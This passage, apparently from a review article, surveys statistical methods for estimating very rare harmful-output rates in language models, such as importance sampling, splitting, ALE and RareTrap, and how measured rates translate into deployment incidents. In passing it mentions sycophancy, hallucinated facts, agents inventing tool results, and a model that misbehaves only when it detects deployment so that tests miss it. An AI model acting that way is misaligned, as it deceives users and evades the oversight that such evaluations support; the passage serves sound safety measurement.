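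ℓ(y) = P(y)/(p × q(y))

This is how many times likelier y is among the target's violations than among the proposal's outputs. Let D be the average of log ℓ(y) over the target's violations. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, when log ℓ(y) is usually close to its average, a sample of about

n ≈ exp(D)

is both necessary and sufficient for the estimate to be close to p in relative terms. For plain sampling, every violation has an ℓ(y) of 1/p, so the formula gives 1/p, or 10,000 samples here. That is the scale at which violations start to appear, and a precise estimate takes some multiple of it.

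The condition on log ℓ(y) is important. The table applies the formula to the examples above, where each kind of violation has probability 0.00005 under the target.

| Proposal's chance of each kind | Relative error, 500 samples | exp(D) | Largest ℓ(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 and 0.00005 (plain sampling) | 450% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 4.5% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.49 and 0.01 | 22% | 7 | 50 |
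| 0.5 and 0.000001 | 2,200% | 707 | 500,000 |

In the last row, exp(D) gives a sample size of about 700, but that many samples would almost certainly miss the second kind of violation. The logarithm of ℓ(y) is 0 for one kind and 13 for the other, so the average of 6.6 is far from both. The full theorem accounts for this spread by leaving a large gap between the sample size that is clearly too small and the one that is clearly enough.

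Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) closed that gap in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* by proving that the estimate's relative error converges to zero exactly when the sample size becomes large compared with ℓ(y) for almost all of the target's violations. In the last row, the sample would have to be much larger than 500,000.

An evaluator usually can't calculate either condition, because both depend on violations that may never have appeared. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this and show that the usual substitute, estimating the variance from the sample, is unreliable. With high probability, the estimated variance falls below any chosen tolerance by the time the sample reaches a size that depends only on the tolerance, however difficult the problem is. In one of their examples, the estimated error stayed fairly small throughout a million samples while the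 true error was large.

They suggest instead checking the largest weight as a share of the total, and treating a typical share below a threshold such as 1% as a sign of convergence. This works in many natural cases, but they give a counterexample in which half of the target's probability is on one outcome that the proposal almost never produces. The check fails in the same way for the one-in-a-million proposal, because the largest share among 250 equal weights is 0.4%, which is below the 1% threshold.

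### Choosing a proposal by cross-entropy

In practice, evaluators have a set of candidate proposals and need to choose one. The cross-entropy method picks the candidate with the smallest D, which is also the one with the smallest sample size by Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula. Written out, with averages over the target's violations,

D = average of log q*(y) − average of log q(y)

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate is the one with the highest average log q(y). An evaluator can estimate this from a pilot sample of k outputs drawn from a mixture of the candidates:

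score of q = (1/k) × Σ w(yᵢ) V(yᵢ) log q(yᵢ)

The weights compare the target with the pilot mixture. The unknown p would only multiply every score by the same constant, so it can be left out. The logarithm heavily penalises a candidate that assigns almost no probability to a known violation, which helps prevent under-coverage, but it can't penalise a candidate for missing violations that the pilot sample also missed.

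Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate p(x) for the 313 StrongREJECT requests. For each of five models, they tuned the proposal on 10% of the requests, then used it for all 313. Candidate proposals that failed more often also tended to differ more from the target, so they weren't always better. On all five models, the candidate chosen by cross-entropy gave the most accurate estimates from 500 samples.

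They then compared estimates from 1,000 proposal samples per request with their earlier estimates from 10,000 plain samples. Most of the estimates agreed closely, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy. This reduction is useful but far smaller than the factor of 10,000 that a nearly ideal proposal would give when p is 0.0001. Requests with a higher p leave less room for improvement, and uneven weights probably explain some of the gap.

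The comparison can't show how well the method works on the rarest failures. At a p of 0.0001, 10,000 plain samples contain one violation on average, so the reference value has a relative error of about 100%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no violations in the plain samples, which made up about 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. A request with a p of 0.00001 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value is at least ten times too high. The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one Phi-4 request is therefore far below the range they could check.

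A second experiment measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. A larger model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as showing the trait only if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

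### Finding failures without examples

Angell and colleagues' approach needs examples of the failure, both to build the candidates and to choose among them. For a failure that occurs once in a billion outputs, finding those examples is itself a rare-event problem. Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, doesn't need such examples. It searches for a proposal using a separate signal that is informative even when no failure has appeared, and limits how far the proposal can drift from the target.

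They tested it on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In most of the events, a particular token appeared somewhere in a short output. These events are harmless, but their probabilities are easy to verify. The model gives every token a probability at each step, so even an output without the token helps estimate its probability of appearing. Adding up the chance of the token's first appearance at each step gives an unbiased reference value. Even for the rarest events, with probabilities around one in a billion, the reference values had relative errors of about 1%.

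For ten GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, and outputs of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including the computation needed to find the proposal, the method used about 950 times less computation than plain sampling. With only 128 samples, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in 10 million was typically a factor of about 15.

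The search takes so much computation that the method is a poor choice for more common events. Iterative unalignment needed about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling to estimate the chance, about 0.26%, that three common words would appear in a given order.

The method also helped less with events that can happen in several ways. When three words had to appear in a fixed order and the probability was about one in 800,000, it needed about 2,100 times fewer samples than plain sampling, not counting the search. When the three words could appear in any order, it needed at most 196 times fewer, even though that event was only about three times as common. A proposal for the second event has to cover every possible order, and a harmful answer can usually take many more forms than three words can. The reduction for real harms may therefore be smaller than the headline figures.

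### Extrapolating from a model that fails often

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, address under-coverage by replacing reweighting with extrapolation. ALE uses two versions of a model, from before and after training that made a failure rarer, to create a series of versions that fail more and more often. It measures the failure rate of one of these and extends a straight line back to the target:

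log(target rate) ≈ log(measured rate) − distance × slope

One batch of outputs provides estimates of both the failure rate and the slope of its log along the series. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so its derivative is the sum of their derivatives. Dividing that derivative by the rate gives the slope of the log failure rate, which is the average, over failing outputs, of how quickly each output's log probability changes along the series. The token probabilities are enough to calculate this change for every failure in the batch.

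ALE chooses which version to measure without judging any outputs. It samples outputs along the series and calculates how far each version has moved from the original model. It then draws about 1,000 outputs from the chosen version and has a judge label them.

The researchers tested ALE on Qwen3-8B, an open model, using coding tasks with both a secure and an insecure solution. One task was to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The researchers compared ALE's estimates with direct counts from much larger samples. Across 41 targets, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count.

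They also applied ordinary importance sampling to the same batches, and to batches from versions chosen by cross-entropy. On short expressions, where each failure takes a single form, cross-entropy selection was the most accurate, with a typical error of a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE. It needed about four times as many labelled outputs as ALE, but ALE's search also used many unlabelled outputs, so the totals were close, at 56,100 outputs for cross-entropy and 50,200 for ALE. ALE therefore helps mainly when labelling is expensive, for example when people have to do it.

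Complete functions can fail in more ways. The next table gives each estimate divided by the direct count for four of the 12 targets, so 1 means the two match. Coverage is the share of the target's known failures whose exact program also appeared in ALE's batch.

| Direct count | Coverage | ALE's extrapolation | Reweighting the same batch | Reweighting, cross-entropy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
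| 0.00012 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0.00010 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 0.00008 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 0.0039 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |

In the first row, both reweighted estimates were more than 60 times too low. The 95% interval for the first of them ran from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count, so in practice reweighting can give far less than half the true rate. In the second row, reweighting gave too high an estimate because one rare failure with a large weight happened to appear in the batch. In the last row, where coverage was high, reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation, which was five times too high. An evaluator could use coverage to decide which estimate to trust, but calculating it requires the target's own failures, which the evaluator can't observe.

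Coverage in the second and third rows seems to be low because safety training changed which kinds of failure remained, as well as how many. After training, all the failures in the direct counts came from code that used the safe function but didn't handle an error properly. This code failed the security test without showing the vulnerability that the test was designed to find. Other sampled failures in the same task used the unsafe function. A version of the model that fails often may therefore mostly produce the kind of failure that training removed.

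In another experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the proposal further from the target in steps. At one step, the reweighted estimates were accurate to within a factor of three for all 35 targets. At a slightly larger step, the median error was still a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. The new batch was missing one output that had supplied 99% of the previous estimate for that target.

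Extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight between the measured version and the target, which nothing guarantees. It also magnifies errors in the slope. In the secret-token example, the target is 5.5 units from the measured version on the paper's scale, so an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7. If the measured version fails too often, the line is already flattening and the estimate is too high. ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the batch fails.

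### Access, long outputs and false flags

All three methods need much more access than an ordinary safety test. The methods from Angell and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues need the model's weights, and ALE needs the full token probabilities of two versions of the model. Developers have these, and anyone can get them for an open model, but an outside evaluator who can only send queries to a commercial system cannot use the methods. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, add that a proposal prepared for one definition of a violation may fail if the definition changes.

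The likelihoods must also reflect the product's temperature and truncation settings, so P(y) is zero for any output containing a token that truncation removes.

As with reweighting between temperatures, the weights become less even as outputs get longer, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of this ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effective sample size is roughly the actual one times exp(−0.01 × length). That is 61% of the actual size for 50 tokens, 0.7% for 500, and practically zero for 5,000. A proposal that differs from the target at only a few tokens would avoid most of this loss. Yang and colleagues tested outputs of at most 50 tokens, and Reichherzer and colleagues capped theirs at 48 for expressions and 160 in the function task they describe in detail.

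Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the estimator to reasoning models and conversations, but tested neither extension. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include the whole chain of reasoning, even if the judge reads only the final answer. For a conversation, the weight is the product of the weights of all the model's turns, and a simulated user has to write the replies. These requirements would be harder to meet for an agent run with hundreds of actions.

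Importance sampling also makes some judge errors far more damaging. Suppose the proposal that fails half the time gives ordinary safe answers the other half. Each safe answer has a weight of about 2, compared with 0.0002 for a real violation. In a batch of 500, the 250 real violations together produce an estimate of 0.0001. If the judge wrongly flags just one safe answer, the estimate rises by 2/500, to 0.0041. The flagged outputs with the largest weights usually determine the estimate, so an evaluator should have people read those first, which is often practical because there are few of them.

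### Checking an estimate without brute force

When p is too small for plain sampling, the importance sampling estimate gives only a lower bound on p. The estimate is never negative and equals p on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times p at most 5% of the time. An evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at least one-twentieth of the estimate. No similar upper bound exists without further assumptions, because the proposal may have missed almost all of the risk. The upper bound matters more for safety, and the rule of three still provides one when outputs sampled from the target model are all harmless.

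Drawing some of the samples from the target limits the weights. If 10% come from the target, no weight can exceed 10. In the last row of the sample-size table, this would reduce the relative error from 2,200% to about 920%, still twice that of plain sampling. A batch of 500 samples would still almost always miss the second kind of violation and give half the true value.

ALE's two estimates provide another check because they depend on different assumptions. A large disagreement, as in the first row of its table, is a clear sign that at least one estimate is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both can be wrong in the same direction. In the third row, for example, extrapolation was eight times too low and reweighting was 18 to 24 times too low.

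Beh and colleagues' condition provides the basis for a more direct test, which requires a few violations found without the proposal, for example in a large plain sample or in user reports. The evaluator calculates ℓ(y) for each one, using the estimated p. If any value is near or above the sample size, the proposal covers that kind of violation too poorly for the estimate to be reliable. In the one-in-a-million example, 50,000 plain samples would have a 92% chance of containing the second kind of violation, and calculating its ℓ(y) would reveal the problem. At a p of one in a billion, the same test would take billions of plain samples, so the developer would probably have to wait for violations to appear in deployment.

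## Which other methods estimate very small probabilities?

An evaluator who has no good proposal distribution for importance sampling can estimate a very small probability in steps, by finding the 10% of outputs closest to a violation, then the closest 10% of those, and so on. If one output in a million is a violation, this takes six steps, because six factors of one in ten multiply to one in a million. Each step needs only enough samples to measure a one-in-ten event.

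### Nested events

This method has two names, multilevel splitting and subset simulation. It needs a score that rises as a sample gets closer to failure. Let F₁ be the event that the score passes a first threshold, F₂ the event that it passes a higher one, and so on up to F_L, the violation itself. Each event contains the next, so

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_L | F_(L−1))

The evaluator draws, say, 1,000 samples and sets the first threshold so that the top 100 pass it. The evaluator then replaces the other 900 with copies of those 100 and changes the copies at random, undoing any change that takes a score back below the threshold. The changes must preserve the original probabilities, so that the new batch resembles 1,000 ordinary samples that happened to pass. The evaluator repeats this with higher thresholds until the next one would reach the score that counts as a violation. If there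 are L batches in total, including the first, and a share r of the last batch are violations, the estimate is 0.1^(L−1) × r.

With six levels of 1,000 independent samples, the relative error is √(6 × 9/1,000), or about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million outputs for the same error. The actual reduction in samples is smaller because changed copies resemble their originals, which makes the samples correlated.

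Parulekar and Liu (2026) trace the version with automatic thresholds to statistical physics and particle simulation in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCARCE* that structural engineers have used subset simulation for over two decades. Engineers usually have a natural score, such as the stress on a beam as a fraction of what it can bear.

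Harm judges rarely provide a score that can rank outputs. A yes-or-no judge gives almost every output the same label, so there is no top 10% to keep. The ideal score for a partly written answer would be the chance that it ends in a violation. But Yang and colleagues observe that before the first token this chance is p, the probability being estimated, so calculating the ideal score means solving the original problem. In practice, evaluators use a rough substitute.

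A poor substitute score can make the method miss violations. If the close variants of some violations all have low scores, small changes to high-scoring samples will almost never produce those violations. The estimate will then usually be too low, and repeated runs won't reveal the error. The same problem occurs when an importance sampling proposal misses a kind of violation.

### Splitting answers while the model writes them

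Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method applies splitting to partial answers. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, whose weights add up to 1. The target model extends each one by a few tokens. The method then sorts them into groups and makes the groups roughly equal in size by copying partial answers in small groups and dropping some from large ones, without changing any group's total weight.

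For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 equally weighted partial answers look dangerous, and the software uses two groups. It replaces the 10 with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002. The estimate of p is the total weight of the finished answers that are violations. The grouping affects the size of the error but doesn't bias the estimate, because the target model writes every token.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. For one story opening, the chance of a toxic continuation was about one in 80,000. Grouping partial stories by the model's internal representations at first and by toxicity score later worked best, needing about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same accuracy. Grouping by toxicity score throughout needed 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling, probably because it is hard to tell from an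 innocent beginning how a story will end. Grouping at random needed more than five times as many.

A saving of one half is modest, but the importance sampling method from Angell and colleagues did worse here. Its estimates varied so much between runs that it would need about 1.6 times as many samples as plain sampling. It's harder to tell which method's average was closest to the truth, because the reference value came from about a million plain samples with only 13 violations and so has a relative error of about 28%.

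Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of a violation changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from about 0.00004 to 0.0003. When they reused the old samples, the Weighted Ensemble versions that grouped by internal representations gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference value. The two methods that had tuned a proposal for the old threshold gave estimates about 60% too low.

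### SCARCE: a score from the judge's own representations

Wang and colleagues take the score from the judge. Their judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, represents each response as a list of 4,096 numbers. After compressing these lists, they score a response by its position along the direction in which responses vary most. A high score marks a response as suspicious, but some suspicious responses are safe and some violations have low scores. They correct for both with labelled responses:

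P(violation) = P(suspicious) × precision/recall

Precision is the share of suspicious responses that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that are suspicious.

Wang and colleagues use this to estimate the violation rate across a population of users, a fraction η of whom attack the model. They assume the other users' ordinary requests produce practically no violations, so the population's rate at each turn is about η times the attackers' success rate. In their data, attackers succeeded 5–25% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, so if one user in 1,000 attacks the model, the population's rate is between 0.005% and 0.025%.

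For values of η from 0.001 to 0.1, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. Wang and colleagues caution that the reference values are themselves uncertain by about 28% in either direction. Each reference value is the measured attack success rate multiplied by the chosen η, not a count of rare violations in a real population. A developer who accepted that formula could calculate the probability without splitting. The experiment mainly tests whether the score can distinguish a few attackers' violations from many ordinary responses.

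The correction also has to match the population. When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and refitting it on labelled responses reduced the error to 2.9%. A change in the violation rate can matter just as much. Suppose the score marks a quarter of violations and one in 100,000 safe responses as suspicious. At a violation rate of 0.0001, 71% of suspicious responses are violations, but at 0.00001 only 20% are. Using the first correction for the second population would make the estimate 3.6 times the true value.

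*SCARCE* includes a guarantee called a uniform upper bound. At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. Like the limit from Markov's inequality in the previous section, this gives only a lower bound on the risk, equal to one-twentieth of the estimate.

### A random walk towards unusual answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov chain sampling, which physicists and chemists developed for rare events in simulations of molecules. The chain starts with one answer and changes it repeatedly, favouring changes that raise a score, g. In the long run it visits each answer y with probability

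P_θ(y) = P(y) × exp(θ × g(y))/Z(θ)

Here P(y) is the answer's ordinary probability, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting θ to zero gives the ordinary distribution, and raising it shifts probability towards answers with high scores.

Each step cuts the current answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The chain keeps the new ending if the score rises, and keeps it with probability exp[θ × (new score − old score)] if the score falls. In slides for a conference talk, Dorman and colleagues give an example in which the score measures reading difficulty. A sentence about the sky that ends with "radiant and dazzling" scores 2.26, and changing "dazzling" to "cloudy" lowers the score to 0.91. With a θ of 0.1, the chain would accept that change 87% of the time.

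The rule doesn't involve P(y), because the model itself proposes the endings. An evaluator therefore needs only a model that will continue a partial answer, not its weights or token probabilities. The evaluator runs chains at several values of θ, then combines them using importance weights to recover the ordinary probabilities.

The researchers tested this on TinyStories-8M, an even smaller story model, with 100-token continuations of a single opening. They measured the text's readability and log-probability. With about 400 million tokens each, plain sampling produced few or no examples in the tails, while the chains produced enough to estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller.

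The slides report a gain of a factor of 100 million, with probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ estimated from about a million samples. That factor is the number of plain samples needed to expect one occurrence, divided by a million, so it doesn't compare the accuracy of the two methods. According to the paper, each property took about eight million generated answers, which would make the factor closer to ten million. A probability of 10⁻¹⁴ is too small to check by direct counting. When the researchers doubled the length of the chains, some tail estimates changed by almost 100%, and they conclude only that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

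Strongly tilted chains often got stuck. One answer gave a character a name that repeated one syllable dozens of times, which scored as extremely hard to read. Almost any change to that text lowers the score, so the chain rarely leaves it. The researchers ran several chains for each value of θ and discarded the values where the chains disagreed. This check doesn't work if every chain misses the same kind of answer.

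Dorman and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't work with a yes-or-no label. Until the chain finds a violation, every answer scores zero, so the chain accepts every change, which amounts to plain sampling. They suggest a graded substitute, such as a count of words that often appear in unsafe text. A word count might work for explicit threats, but a substitute for subtly bad medical advice would be much harder to find.

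### Searching for inputs, or modelling activations

In Dorman and colleagues' setup, all the randomness comes from the output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the opposite case, in which inputs are random and the model always picks its most likely next token. They were the first to systematically compare methods for estimating how often a random input makes the model pick a particular rare token.

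The tests used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal characters and English words. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, while the reference values came from about 4.3 billion runs. A one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in that many runs, so the smallest reference values are rough.

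Two of their methods use importance sampling over inputs, favouring those that raise the target token's logit and then reweighting the results. The other two extrapolate from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) without searching for an input that produces the token.

The better of the activation methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the activations just before the final step for a sample of ordinary inputs. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs the first part from every input with the second part from every other. About 65,000 inputs give 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token. QLD assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

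Importance sampling performed best at all three model sizes. Wu and Hilton still want better activation methods, because importance sampling works only if the search finds an input that causes the failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random. A model that misbehaves only when it detects that it has been deployed could pose a similar problem, because its failures might be very hard to trigger in a test.

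Their other reason is that a developer could train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this means finding failing inputs and training on them, which developers already do. With an activation method, the developer could lower the estimate without finding any failing input, so the training might also reduce failures that searches miss.

The ranking of the methods depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored them. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, their loss was

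p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

This is infinite when the estimate is zero, and many estimates were zero. They therefore adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that, in practice, an evaluator wouldn't know those probabilities. In the unadjusted results, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

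Parulekar and Liu's method applies splitting to activations. Its score is the gap between the target token's logit and the highest other logit, which gives the gradual measure of progress that splitting needs. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. QLD did better under the loss above, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but 1.4 for one ten times too high. A developer who mainly fears missing a risk might reasonably choose QLD despite its bias.

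The splitting method draws activations from a distribution fitted to real ones. Some estimates were far too low where the fit was poor, especially on hexadecimal text. Both studies also define a failure as a single token, although most serious harms take many tokens to express. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a dangerous token.

### Extrapolating from a less safe version

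ALE, from the previous section, extrapolates a failure rate to the target from a less safe version of the model, such as one from before safety training. A simpler approach measures the rate at several points between the two models and extends a line through them. At each token, the software mixes the two models' logits:

mixed logit = α × target logit + (1 − α) × less safe logit

An α of 0 gives the less safe model, and an α of 1 gives the target. If an answer depends on one choice between refusing and complying, the log odds of a violation are exactly linear in α. When violations are rare, the log of the violation rate is also almost linear.

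For example, suppose the less safe model fails half the time and the target fails once in a million. The mixture fails 5.9% of the time at an α of 0.2 and 0.4% of the time at 0.4. With 10,000 outputs at each point, the evaluator would see about 590 and 40 violations. A line through these points gives an estimate of the target's rate that is typically off by a factor of 1.9. By contrast, 20,000 outputs from the target would have only a 2% chance of containing a violation.

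For longer answers, the straight line is an empirical assumption, and it can fail when violations take several forms. Suppose the target and the less safe model both also produce a second kind of violation once in 50,000 outputs. Almost all violations at both measured points would still be of the first kind, so the line would predict about one in a million, but the true rate would be about 20 times higher. Measuring closer to the target would help, but violations are rarer there, so measuring their rate takes more samples.

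### Testing a model through its public interface

Most of these methods need access that outside evaluators don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, which needs only prompts and responses. RareTrap turns each set of 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a second, openly available model. It then applies splitting to the sets by keeping those whose prompts produced the most extreme responses, changing them slightly, and testing the new prompts.

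The researchers measured very long answers and repetitive answers, two behaviours with natural scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the top tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last batch reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of a response that long is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

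The Claude estimate took 3,700 responses. If the samples at every level were independent, its relative error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need about 100,000 responses to match that. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four cases and found that they agreed closely on average. They make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

The estimates apply only to RareTrap's artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues state that they aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, which suggests that they bear little resemblance to ordinary requests. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of the second model. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated chance of a very long answer was 54.5% with prompts from its own vocabulary, but 0.9% with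 prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary. Models can be compared by using the same source of prompts for all of them, though their ranking may change with a different source.

RareTrap could in principle measure harmful content, but it would need a finer harm score than many judges give. Eshra and colleagues warn that tied scores can bias the estimate.

### How the methods compare

The table lists the access each method needs, the source of randomness in its tests, the smallest probability tested and the main way it can fail.

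| Method | Access needed | What is random | Smallest probability tested | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Internal representations, partial answers | Outputs | About 10⁻⁵ | Groups don't separate promising partial answers |
| SCARCE (Wang and colleagues) | Judge's representations, labelled violations | Conversations in a constructed population | About 10⁻⁴ in the main results | Correction doesn't fit the population |
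| Tilted Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | Continuations of partial answers | Outputs | 10⁻¹⁴, with no direct check | Chain gets stuck |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Weights, exact input probabilities | Inputs | 10⁻⁹ | Search finds no failing input |
| QLD (Wu and Hilton) | Activations | Inputs | 10⁻⁹ | Parts aren't independent |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Activations, final layer | Inputs | 10⁻⁹ | Fitted distribution is wrong |
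| Extrapolation between models (ALE) | Token probabilities of two versions | Outputs | A few in 100,000 | Line bends before the target |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and responses | Inputs, and outputs for commercial models | About 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Prompts don't resemble real use |

The simplest tests involve the smallest probabilities. The tests at probabilities of 10⁻⁹ concern single tokens in tiny models, and those at 10⁻¹⁴ concern readability and log-probability in children's stories. For harmful answers from models with billions of parameters, the probabilities that researchers have checked against direct counts are mostly above 10⁻⁵.

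Whether a method samples outputs or inputs determines which statistic it can estimate. Methods that sample outputs to a fixed query estimate p(x), so an evaluator who wants the mean violation rate μ has to repeat them for many queries. At Dorman and colleagues' budget of 400 million tokens for one opening, 1,000 queries would take 400 billion tokens. Methods that sample inputs estimate an average over queries directly, but the ones tested so far draw from artificial distributions of random tokens. To estimate μ for a real product, they would need a way to make small changes to realistic conversations while preserving how often each kind of conversation occurs.

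## How do measured rates translate into incidents in deployment?

Suppose that a test puts a model's mean violation rate μ at one in a million, and the model answers ten million queries a day. The expected number of violations, Qμ, is then ten a day. If each query fails independently, the chance of a day with none is

P(no violations) = (1 − μ)^Q ≈ exp(−Qμ)

If ten violations are expected per day, the probability of a day with none is 0.000045, or about one day in 22,000. Daily counts would follow a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so most days would have between 7 and 13 violations.

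The expected number of violations is the sum of each response's probability of being a violation, even if violations aren't independent. But the chance of a day without violations depends on whether they are independent, and in real traffic they often aren't.

### When violations come in bursts

Suppose instead that violations come in bursts of 100, with one burst every ten days on average. The mean is still ten violations a day, but the chance of a day with none is exp(−0.1), or 90%. In general, for bursts of size b, that chance is exp(−Qμ/b).

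| | Independent violations | Bursts of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of none in a day | 0.0045% | 90% |
| Chance of none in a week | Practically zero | 50% |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 3.2 | 32 |
| Relative error of μ after 30 days of complete records | 6% | 58% |

So a developer who sees no violations in the first week after a release could be badly misled. The last row follows from the number of separate events in 30 days, which is about 300 if violations are independent but only about three if they come in bursts.

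Shared prompts are one cause of bursts. A company may build a template into an app and send it with every customer's request. If the template has a p(x) of 0.001, 100,000 uses produce about 100 violations. Changes in the system are another cause. If a safety filter breaks one day in ten, and the model produces 100 violations that day and none on the others, 90% of days are again clean.

A random sample of traffic usually hides this pattern. If an evaluator grades one message in 10,000, a burst of 100 has a 1% chance of contributing a violation to the sample, and almost no chance of contributing two. The estimate of μ is still right on average, but the sampled violations look independent. To find bursts, the evaluator has to grade every message from a given period, account or template.

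### Retries and users who stop after a success

Users who get a refusal may ask again, so the number of queries also depends on the model's answers. Suppose a user repeats a request with violation probability p until it produces a violation, or gives up after k attempts. On average, each user gets 1 − (1 − p)^k violations and makes [1 − (1 − p)^k]/p attempts. The ratio of violations to attempts is p, so stopping after a success doesn't change the violation rate per output for a single request.

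Retrying until a request succeeds changes the rate for a mixture of requests, because users retry more when success is rare. If half of users make a request that succeeds with probability 0.5 on each attempt, the other half make one that succeeds with probability 0.001, and everyone gives up after 100 attempts, the second half make most of the attempts.

| | One attempt each | Up to 100 attempts each |
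|---|---|---|
| Violations as a share of outputs | 25% | 1.1% |
| Violations per 100 users | 25 | 55 |

A developer who tracked only the share of outputs that were violations would see a large improvement, even though the number of violations had more than doubled. A test with one output per request does not give either figure in the right-hand column.

People also rarely repeat themselves word for word. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back against its answer, compared with 9% of the others. Anthropic thinks the pressure itself makes it harder for the model to stay neutral. Some of the difference may come from the topic, since users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships, where sycophancy was also unusually common.

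### Long agent runs

Converting a rate per action into a rate per agent run also depends on how failures cluster. In the earlier example, each of an agent's 300 actions had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a violation, so about one run in 330 contained a violation, and those runs almost always contained just one. If instead a failing run commits a violation at every action, the same rate per action means only one run in 100,000 fails, but that run contains 300 violations.

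The two cases need different safeguards. A monitor that halts a run after its first violation would prevent nearly all the violations in the second case but almost none in the first. The developer would have to block an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's data, before it happens.

Failures in real runs probably cluster to some extent. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so an agent that loses access to a service may be riskier for the rest of the run.

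### Forecasting rates by replaying conversations

These conversions all start from a rate that a developer measured before release. To test whether such rates predict real ones, Williams and colleagues used deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with an older one. They compared their forecasts with later ChatGPT traffic for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The study used 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of three earlier models.

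The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 graded the replies in both the simulations and the real traffic, using the same instructions.

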